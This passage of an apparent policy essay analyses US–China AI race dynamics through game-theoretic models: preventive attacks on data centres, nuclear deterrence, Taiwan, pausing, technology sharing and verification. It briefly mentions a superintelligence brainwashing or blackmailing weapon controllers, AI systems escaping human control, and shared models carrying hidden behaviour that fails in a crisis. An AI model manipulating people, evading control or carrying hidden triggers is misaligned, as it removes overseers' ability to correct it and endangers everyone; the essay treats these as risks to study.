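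The main alternative is to make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing, hiding and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prioritizes resilience over winning the race or slowing it down.

This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Mueller, who also has a chapter in the RAND collection, mentions the idea of leaving American AI facilities open to attack to reassure other states, but a government cannot do that while also protecting the same buildings. By Powell's logic, protecting them can itself be a rapid shift in power. If a rival can destroy a data centre this year but won't be able to next year, it has a reason to attack before the defences are finished.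 Building them early, before the facilities matter much, would avoid this.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The two-period example assumes that A's share of the later prize depends on its chance of winning a war. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have largely broken that connection, and that AI would not restore it. He doubts that a disarming first strike would work, and he also denies that a much richer or better-armed state can do much to a nuclear rival that can retaliate.

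Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, and despite having more warheads, tanks and wealth, it has not forced the Kim family to give up its nuclear programme. An invasion would still be unsafe if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

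Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if it is weaker.

A perfect missile defence would change this, but Fearon thinks states would find ways around it. They could deliver bombs with hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, send them to a port in an underwater drone, or smuggle small ones into the enemy's country in advance. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. States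 can also reduce the danger by cutting these systems off from outside networks.

In the two-period example, suppose A's nuclear weapons let it keep 550 of the later prize however strong B became. Peace would then be worth 650 to A, the same as fighting now, even before A considered the risk of nuclear war. Secure nuclear forces therefore limit what the declining state can lose by waiting and raise what it can lose by fighting, and both effects reduce the temptation to attack early.

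Nuclear deterrence does less to protect export markets or influence abroad, so a declining state could still lose a great deal. Fearon accepts that early users of AI might seize marginal territory, but he guesses that better targeting would help defenders more because attackers have to cross open ground.

Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers such powers fanciful. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on what superintelligence could do. They compare people who speculate about how it might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but a government could use it to justify fearing anything. Fearon at least identifies specific steps that an attacker would have to get right.

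Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe. So even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent next year might attack this year.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Estimates of how likely preventive conflict is vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues among those who think it least likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

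Clark (2025), in issue 430 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, quotes the framework's four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how far leaders think a conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. These are nearly the same conditions that made A attack in the two-period example.

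Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that has a monopoly but expects others to catch up is also a declining state in Powell's sense. Having seen what AGI can do, it would have less reason to doubt that the stakes were high, and AGI might give it better means of attack. A state without AGI has more to fear, but it would have to attack based on a forecast and with weaker tools. If this is right, faster diffusion reassures followers but can also give a leader a reason to attack, by persuading it that its advantage will not last.

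Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would attack over AI. The first is that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, which does not exist yet, and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The two-period example can include such doubts. Suppose A thinks there may be a leap in AI that raises the later prize to 1,000 and cuts A's chance of winning to 40%, but that otherwise the prize will stay at 100 and its chance of winning at 60%. A then prefers war only if it thinks the chance of the leap is above 20%.

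Chinese leaders may well be below any such threshold. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China will watch American AI projects closely and can learn a lot about them, but doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in America. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy it. If so, sabotaging those companies would also set China back.

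Disbelief offers only temporary protection, though. It could disappear within weeks if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly, and Rendall and colleagues think governments would be most willing to risk war at that point. Leaders who had dismissed the possibility would then have little time to think and no agreements to rely on.

Another reason for doubt is that cyberattacks may fail to stop an AI programme, and missile strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to delay a possible nuclear weapon, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

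Even a small risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefit of attacking early. In the two-period example, fighting now was better for A than peace by 160. If a nuclear exchange would mean a loss of 10,000 for A, ten times the later prize, a 1.6% risk of one would cancel that advantage. But suppose A also believes that peace carries a 10% chance of an equally large loss, because B might use superintelligence to destroy it, and that an early war would remove this danger. A should then accept a nuclear risk of up to 11.6%. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

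Covert sabotage is more likely than open war because it costs less and the victim may not know whom to blame. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough either, since a state that is losing the race might welcome a setback to both sides. However, an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to change the outcome. If several such attacks failed, the government behind them would have to decide whether to launch one that its rival would be certain to notice.

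### Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan's status could already lead to a conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

Taiwan's chip plants give Beijing a way to slow American AI without striking American territory. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they could blockade Taiwan and cut off most of the new chips that American companies need. China would lose less, because export controls already block its access to most of the best chips. But a blockade would not affect the chips already running in American data centres, so it would come too late to stop a breakthrough that was months away. It would make more sense against a lead that depended on years of further construction.

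AI could also affect the timing of a war that China wanted for other reasons. Fearon suggests that if China were first to use AI to improve its targeting, it might try to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and the United States could protect them by dispersing them and keeping them mobile. China would have a reason to attack before its advantage disappeared if it expected the United States to do that or to catch up in AI, but it would have a reason to wait if it expected its own position to improve.

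In Fearon's auction, Taiwan is dangerous because both governments might bid high, accepting a large risk of nuclear war. Beijing's claim gives it a strong interest in the island. Washington has more to lose now that the United States depends on Taiwanese chips than it did when Taiwan mainly exported cheap manufactured goods. Each government might accept more nuclear risk as advanced AI becomes more important. Mueller also warns that if the two countries went to war over Taiwan, even for reasons other than AI, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions.

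## AI races in which both sides can lose

A state that wins an AI race could still lose control of its AI system, meaning that people could no longer meaningfully constrain the system even when it acted in ways they did not intend. A system powerful enough to defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so winning the race would not protect that country. Most weapons threaten the enemy far more than their owner, but loss of control would endanger both sides, whichever of them caused it.

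Both governments therefore have a reason to be careful. Whether that slows either of them down depends on how the danger compares with the reward for being first.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced this problem to a few numbers. Two states each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them will certainly reach AGI first. It receives a prize worth A, and the other receives a smaller prize worth B for adopting the technology later. (A and B are prizes here, not states.)

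If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the state that holds back comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Any acceleration by either state harms both by an amount c, which covers harm from loss of control, the misuse of AI to build weapons, and instability between the great powers.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. If neither state accelerates, each expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. A state that accelerates alone expects

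0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − c = 82 − c,

while its rival expects 58 − c. If both accelerate, each expects 70 − c.

| | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for it, 53 for its rival | 62 for it, 38 for its rival | 2 for it, −22 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each | −10 each |

When c is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating is better if the rival holds back (77 against 70) and also if the rival accelerates (65 against 53). When c is 20, it is a coordination game, because a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (70 against 62). The dividing line is what a state gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger:

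(0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 60 = 12.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 12 and a coordination game if c is above it.

Accelerating improves a state's expected prize by 12 whatever its rival does. But it adds to the danger only if the rival holds back, because a rival that accelerates has already endangered both. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, a state should hold back when q × c is above 12. When c is 20, it needs to be more than 60% confident that its rival will hold back, but when c is 80, it only needs to be more than 15% confident.

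If zero represents a world without AGI, both states gain a great deal when c is 5, because each expects 65 even after a race. They still race, although each would expect 5 more if both held back. Convincing the two governments that AGI would benefit them both would not stop this race, since they may already believe it.

When c is 80, a race leaves both states worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a state that stopped alone would get −22 instead of −10. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a related model to explain why the United States and China are spending more on AI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. He finds that raising the damage from ruin widens the conditions under which a rational state deploys AGI at a net loss to society, rather than deterring the race. In RAND's model, a higher c can prevent a race between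 states that expect restraint from each other, but it gives neither a reason to stop once both expect a race.

These results depend on the assumption that one accelerating state creates the whole danger. If each state that accelerated added 20 to the cost for both, each would get 30 from a race and 38 from holding back alone. Each would then hold back whatever the other did. If the first to accelerate added only 5 and the second added another 20, the game would be Chicken. A state would get 77 from accelerating alone, 53 from holding back alone, and 45 from a race.

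RAND also treats each country as a single player that directs its companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that spreading the same resources over more companies leads the companies to favour speed and raises the risk of disaster. They also find that, above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Even if two governments both wanted restraint, they would therefore still have to restrain the companies competing inside their own borders.

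### Why larger gains can make the race worse

Suppose AI's benefits are ten times larger, so A is 1,000 and B is 400, but c is still 20. The dividing line rises from 12 to 120, so c is now below it and the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In Drexler's argument, abundance favours peace when fighting would put the growth at risk. Here, larger benefits only raise the reward for coming first, because the loss from haste, c, stays the same.

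A disaster might also destroy the benefits of AGI, in which case the loss would grow with those benefits. Suppose acceleration has no downside unless disaster strikes, in which case both states get nothing. With prizes of 100 and 40, the expected payoff from accelerating alone is 82 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so holding back is better if the risk of disaster is above about 15%. The threshold is the same with prizes of 1,000 and 400.

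But governments already have a lot to lose. If a disaster would also destroy existing wealth and lives worth 1,000 to each state, holding back becomes the better choice with the original prizes once the risk of disaster is just over 1%. With prizes ten times larger, the risk would have to be above 6.6%. The more a government expects to gain from AGI, the more danger it should accept to get there first, unless it also comes to see disaster as worse.

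### Why the threat of retaliation weakens

Repeated play can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but in RAND's model the contest ends when AGI arrives. A state that cheats and wins therefore has little to fear from a rival that speeds up afterwards.

To see how much this matters, suppose c is 5 and both states promise to hold back, but to accelerate permanently if the other does. Keeping the promise is worth 70. A state that breaks it expects 77 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond, and 65 otherwise. If the chance of AGI arriving in that time is 10%, cheating is worth

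0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 65 = 66.2,

so the promise holds. If the chance is 60%, cheating is worth 72.2 and the promise fails. The tipping point is about 42%.

That chance depends on how quickly the rival notices. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, a rival that responds within a month faces a 5% risk of being too late. One that needs a year faces a 46% risk, which is high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Verification therefore matters more as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues probably underestimate the problem, because they assume that accelerating does not make AGI arrive sooner.

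They also allow for what states earn from AI before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, an average of nine rounds pass before it arrives. If faster development earned each state 1 more in each of those rounds, a race would be worth 65 + 9 = 74 to each, more than the 70 from mutual restraint. Both governments would then prefer to race, as in Deadlock. Profitable AI products and useful military software could have this effect long before anyone builds AGI.

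### The claim that racing defeats itself

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence often assume that it would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that it makes the race self-defeating. One state could gain such an advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden leap would leave almost no time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and existing methods might not work on something so much more capable. In RAND's terms, a government that thinks A − B is enormous should also think c is large.

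Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack to stop the project, and that winning could destroy what the winner was defending. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried project would also leave little room for public oversight. An American victory over Chinese authoritarianism could therefore end American democracy, which would reduce the value of A to most Americans.

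Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite unreliable inspections could give it enough confidence to do so. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 to each state instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one half.

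They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cared only about its own country's survival would build the system, even at a 10% risk of human extinction. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

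*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in three steps.

| | Neither races | State races alone | State holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

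The final game is a stag hunt. The paper emphasizes the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the order still depends on the last step. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Only the assumed benefits of cooperation make holding back strictly better when the rival also holds back, and critics doubt that cooperation is possible.

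Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case, because they count the extra danger only when both states race. If one racing state endangers everyone, as RAND assumes, the value of racing alone should also fall by 1 in the first step. It would then be 2 by the third row, and mutual restraint would be better than racing alone even without added benefits from cooperation.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. A government's own choice also affects what its rival does. Suppose c is 5 in RAND's model, and China has a 90% chance of holding back if it sees the United States hold back, but only a 10% chance if the United States races. Restraint would then be worth 68.3 to the United States and racing 66.2, even though the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. If China had already decided to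 race, American restraint could not influence that choice and would lose this benefit.

### Would states pause out of self-interest?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Critics replied that no state would stop while its rivals continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that pausing can be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the institute.

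In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both states C. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is none. The formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched states:

| | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
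|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, speed matters a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, speed matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds are low if catastrophe could mean extinction, since few governments would consider extinction only nine times as bad as winning is good.

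These thresholds depend heavily on the 15% figure. If racing gave the same head start with only a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, C would have to be about 25 for a stable mutual pause and 113 for a state to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. But the danger that researchers see in AI is different from the danger that racing adds, and the model assumes that a pause removes all of the danger.

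A pause also has surprisingly few downsides in this model, because one of the two states still wins safely and neither loses anything by getting superintelligence later. A government that expected a pause to delay cures or economic growth by decades would need a stronger reason to accept one.

The model also shows that a leader may have to pause alone, because its rival may keep racing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved the same way, and the loser gets nothing. If speed matters as much as in the top row, the leader does best to pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The follower keeps racing until C is above about 3.6, because racing, though risky, is its only realistic chance of winning.

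Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that several countries then created. However, officials can fund safety research without being willing to slow down, and the American government called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. The paper examines when two rival companies would slow development without a government forcing them.

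Each company can change its speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. While the more advanced company's development is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Racing makes a company's own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β.

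Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, which is worth having only if the annual risk of disaster is below 5%. When the risk is constant, Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) = 5% and (1 − g)α = 10%.

Below 5%, the companies cannot sustain a shared safe pace. Between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each company expects. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. If safety research moved at 80% of the fastest development speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because companies would give up less growth by waiting for it. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, as well as making AI safer.

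In a model where only the most advanced system creates risk, unlike RAND's, a company racing from behind adds no danger until it catches up. The leader can therefore protect everyone for a while by slowing down, even if its rival keeps racing. The race in this model also has no finish line, so companies can still punish cheating later.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that raced in secret would build a lead that its rival could not immediately erase. The longer models stay hidden, the more attractive cheating becomes. Suppose the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, and neither can see the other's new models until their release. If the risk is 5.5% a year, they can sustain a safe pace only if models stay hidden for less than about a year. If the risk is 7%, they can sustain it even if models stay hidden for almost five years.

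Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments would lose more than profits in a disaster, which should make them more cautious than the companies in the model. But governments may also fear being conquered or dominated by a rival, a fear the model leaves out.

### The case for racing

A government can believe that AI is very dangerous and still think c is small, because c is only the extra danger that comes from haste. If a careful project had a 10% chance of ending in disaster and a hurried one had an 11% chance, slowing down would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need the most capable systems to learn how to control them, and can use those systems as research assistants. On this view, a slower race would delay much of the safety research. It would also delay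 the benefits of AI, including treatments for people who are dying now.

The rival may also refuse to stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays made an influential case for an American race, as calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that soon after the call for a ban, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In RAND's coordination game with c at 20, a government should accelerate if it thinks China is less than 60% likely to hold back.

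A lead could also give the leader more time to work on safety. Suppose the United States thinks an American victory carries a 5% risk of disaster and a Chinese victory carries a 25% risk. If racing raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50% and leaves those risks unchanged, the overall risk falls from 19% to 15%. But if racing also makes the American project more dangerous, so that an American victory carries a risk above 13%, the overall risk rises.

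Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader would have time to spare, because a close race would force it to put almost everything into speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use to a government unwilling to stop.

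In early 2026, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He wanted to deny China advanced chips because it was several years behind in making them, and he saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

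Slowing a rival could make it safer for the leader to slow down too. Suppose chip controls gave the United States an 80% chance of winning at equal speed and a 70% chance if it alone held back. With A − B at 60, the United States would then gain only 6 from accelerating, instead of 12, so a smaller danger would be enough to justify holding back. But the leader could still choose not to slow down, and its rival would have little reason to trust it.

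### Why informed people disagree

Two people can accept all of this reasoning and still disagree about racing if they have different beliefs about c, x and A − B.

| Belief | x | A − B | c above which restraint can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.3 | 60 | 12 |
| Speed hardly affects who wins | 0.45 | 60 | 3 |
| The second state gets most of the benefits too | 0.3 | 20 | 4 |
| Speed usually decides who wins | 0.1 | 60 | 24 |
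| The winner subjugates the loser | 0.3 | 200 | 40 |

The last row sets B to −100, although RAND assumes that even the second state gains. If c is 10, mutual restraint can hold only in the second and third rows.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, take a position close to the third row. They call AI competition a stag hunt partly because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. This is a good reason to expect a smaller gap between first and second place in medicine or consumer software. It is less convincing for military uses, where the benefit often comes from having something the enemy lacks.

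Evidence could narrow some of these disagreements. Data on how quickly rivals copy new models could help estimate A − B, and safety research could help estimate c. But nobody can observe how often superintelligent systems escape control until someone builds them, so governments may have to choose while experts still disagree about the most important number.

One government's belief that the danger is small can be enough to start a race. Suppose Washington thinks c is 5 and Beijing thinks it is 20. Washington will accelerate regardless of what it expects Beijing to do. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but if it understands Washington's view, it will accelerate too, because it values racing at 50 and holding back alone at 38. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore needs its rival to share that fear. This gives it a reason to tell the rival about dangerous failures in its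 own laboratories that it would otherwise keep secret.

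## Agreements between rivals and how they could be enforced

A government can warn its rival about a dangerous failure without any agreement. Agreeing to slow down together or to share the gains from AI is harder, because the terms must leave both sides better off than no deal, each side must be able to detect cheating by the other, and neither can have a reason to break the deal later.

Suppose a race would be worth 60 to one rival, A, and 20 to the other, B, while mutual restraint would produce 100 for them to divide. If A gets 70 and B gets 30, both prefer the deal to racing. But if A could gain another 15 by cheating in secret, and would fall back to 60 if B caught it, A will cheat unless the chance of being caught is above 60%. And if A's lead later grows until a race is worth 75 to it, A will leave the agreement openly, however good the inspections are.

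### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a deal in which the leader in a technology race gives the laggard some of its technology and the laggard stops competing. They took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and expected help with civilian nuclear power in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these countries' nuclear sites and gives technical advice.

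In the model, each state builds up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery is useful in itself and has a small chance of leading to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both race. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting.

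In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of success, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI. The winner of the race then gains 1 in every later period, and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's head start | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers the deal | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Prefers the deal | Prefers the deal | Deal |
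| 3 or more | Prefers to stop sharing | Prefers the deal | Race |

A laggard that is very close has too good a chance of winning to give up racing, and a leader that is very far ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing its discoveries. With these numbers, and with payoffs losing 5% of their value each period, a leader certain of winning would gain about 8.6 by withholding its next discovery and lose only about 6.4 from the race that followed. The distant laggard would still race if the leader stopped sharing, because a period of research would bring it discoveries worth 3.4 on average, more than the 1.25 it would give up, including losses from accidents.

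Whether the gap has to be in the middle depends on how harmful accidents are and how valuable discoveries are. If accidents are harmful enough, even a leader that is far ahead will keep sharing to prevent the laggard from causing more of them. If each discovery brings little benefit, a distant laggard gives up without any deal. But if discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. That is worrying for AI, which companies and armed forces already find very useful.

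Higher stakes can help sustain sharing, though. If losing the race lowers a country's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in this example prefers to stop sharing at every gap, because it has less to lose from a race.

Stafford and Trager found cases in which a leader can keep a laggard from racing only by sharing technology, not by paying cash. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until it would not race even without payment and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing while it still has a chance, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to race.

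The history of the NPT supports part of this argument. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many other countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. Some of these countries could have built a bomb within a few years, so the superpowers had reason to listen. They revised the treaty to promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

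It is less clear how much of this success came from the technology. American security guarantees also persuaded some allies not to build a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argues that the NPT was not a trade, because the United States was not committed to helping countries that signed and did help some that had not. Other studies they cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

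AI would be a harder case. A power station's fuel is not pure enough for a bomb, and inspectors can measure its purity. A model that helps design drugs may also be good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, so the leader would struggle to find technology that was valuable to its rival but harmless to itself. China would also have to accept that the United States would reach the most powerful systems first. It may be unwilling to, because its best models are only months behind, although its shortage of chips puts it further behind than that.

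### Sharing the models themselves

The leader could instead share its best models, which cost almost nothing to copy. Suppose a model is worth 30 to A if only A has it. If A gives B a copy, B also gains 30, but competition from B reduces A's benefit to 25. Their combined benefit rises from 30 to 55, and both gain if B pays A between 5 and 30.

An agreement to share AI models could also make racing less attractive. In RAND's model of the race, with a prize of 100 for the first state and 40 for the second, restraint could hold only if the danger from haste was above 12. If the winner had to share its models and this raised the second prize to 80, a danger above 4 would be enough. But this raises the usual commitment problem, because the winner would decide whether to share after it had won. The states could avoid this by exchanging each new model as it appeared, though the leading state would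 give more than it received.

If A, the leader, shares a model with B, it can't take it back. If B promised restraint in return, B could break the promise and keep the model, and A could punish it only by withholding the next one. People in B could remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Every extra copy gives thieves another target. B would also worry that A's model might contain hidden behaviour that would make it fail in a crisis, which researchers have no reliable way to rule out.

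Sharing models would not share the chips to run them, so the United States would keep its advantage in computing power.

The leader could instead offer access over the internet, so that the laggard could use the technology without getting the file. The leader could then watch for misuse and cut off access if the laggard broke the agreement. But the laggard would depend on a supplier that could also cut it off for other reasons, as has already happened to Chinese companies that relied on American chips.

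Some sharing happens without any agreement. Chinese companies publish the weights of leading models, and Beijing is using this openness to win support in other countries, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Publishing the weights spreads the benefits, but those who download a model don't have to promise restraint in return.

### Leading first and sharing later

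In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies should first gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. He hoped that even its strongest adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

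The commitment problem also applies to this offer. Suppose the coalition promises its rival 200, but the rival could expect only 50 from fighting once the coalition is ahead. The coalition could then give the rival 50 and keep the rest. If the rival can get 100 by resisting today, it should accept the offer only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the coalition will keep its promise.

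The coalition might treat its rivals generously. It would be rich enough to afford this, and the United States did help its defeated enemies recover after 1945. But Germany and Japan had already surrendered, and the United States wanted their help against the Soviet Union. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, it offered to give up its weapons and put atomic energy under international control once inspections were working. The Soviet Union was wary of the offer because it would have had to abandon its own programme before the Americans disarmed. It refused, and tested its first bomb three years later.

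The coalition could make its offer more convincing by delivering some benefits early. It might supply medicines and AI services to neutral countries now, or give its rival shares in the companies expecting to profit. It could also leave the rival's nuclear deterrent alone. However, giving away more in advance would leave the coalition with a smaller lead.

China's leaders might also reject a promise they believed. If accepting it meant supporting a coalition that promoted democracy, doing so could threaten their hold on power, and cheap medicine would not compensate them for that. SiliconANGLE reports that Amodei's January 2026 essay warned of abuse within democracies and called for "guardrails for everyone". Chinese officials who agreed with that warning would have even less reason to rely on the coalition's good intentions.

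Amodei's proposal therefore works best with countries that have no realistic chance of leading in AI. They give up little by accepting, and the coalition would have a continuing reason to keep them on its side. The main rival, however, could see the coalition's attempt to gain a lead as a reason for sabotage or war.

### Verification through chips and data centres

Under any agreement to slow down, each side would need to verify that the other was keeping its promises. Chips are a good place to start because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that large data centres need. Stafford and Trager add that a state could not cheat on a large scale without hiring people and buying equipment, which others would probably notice.

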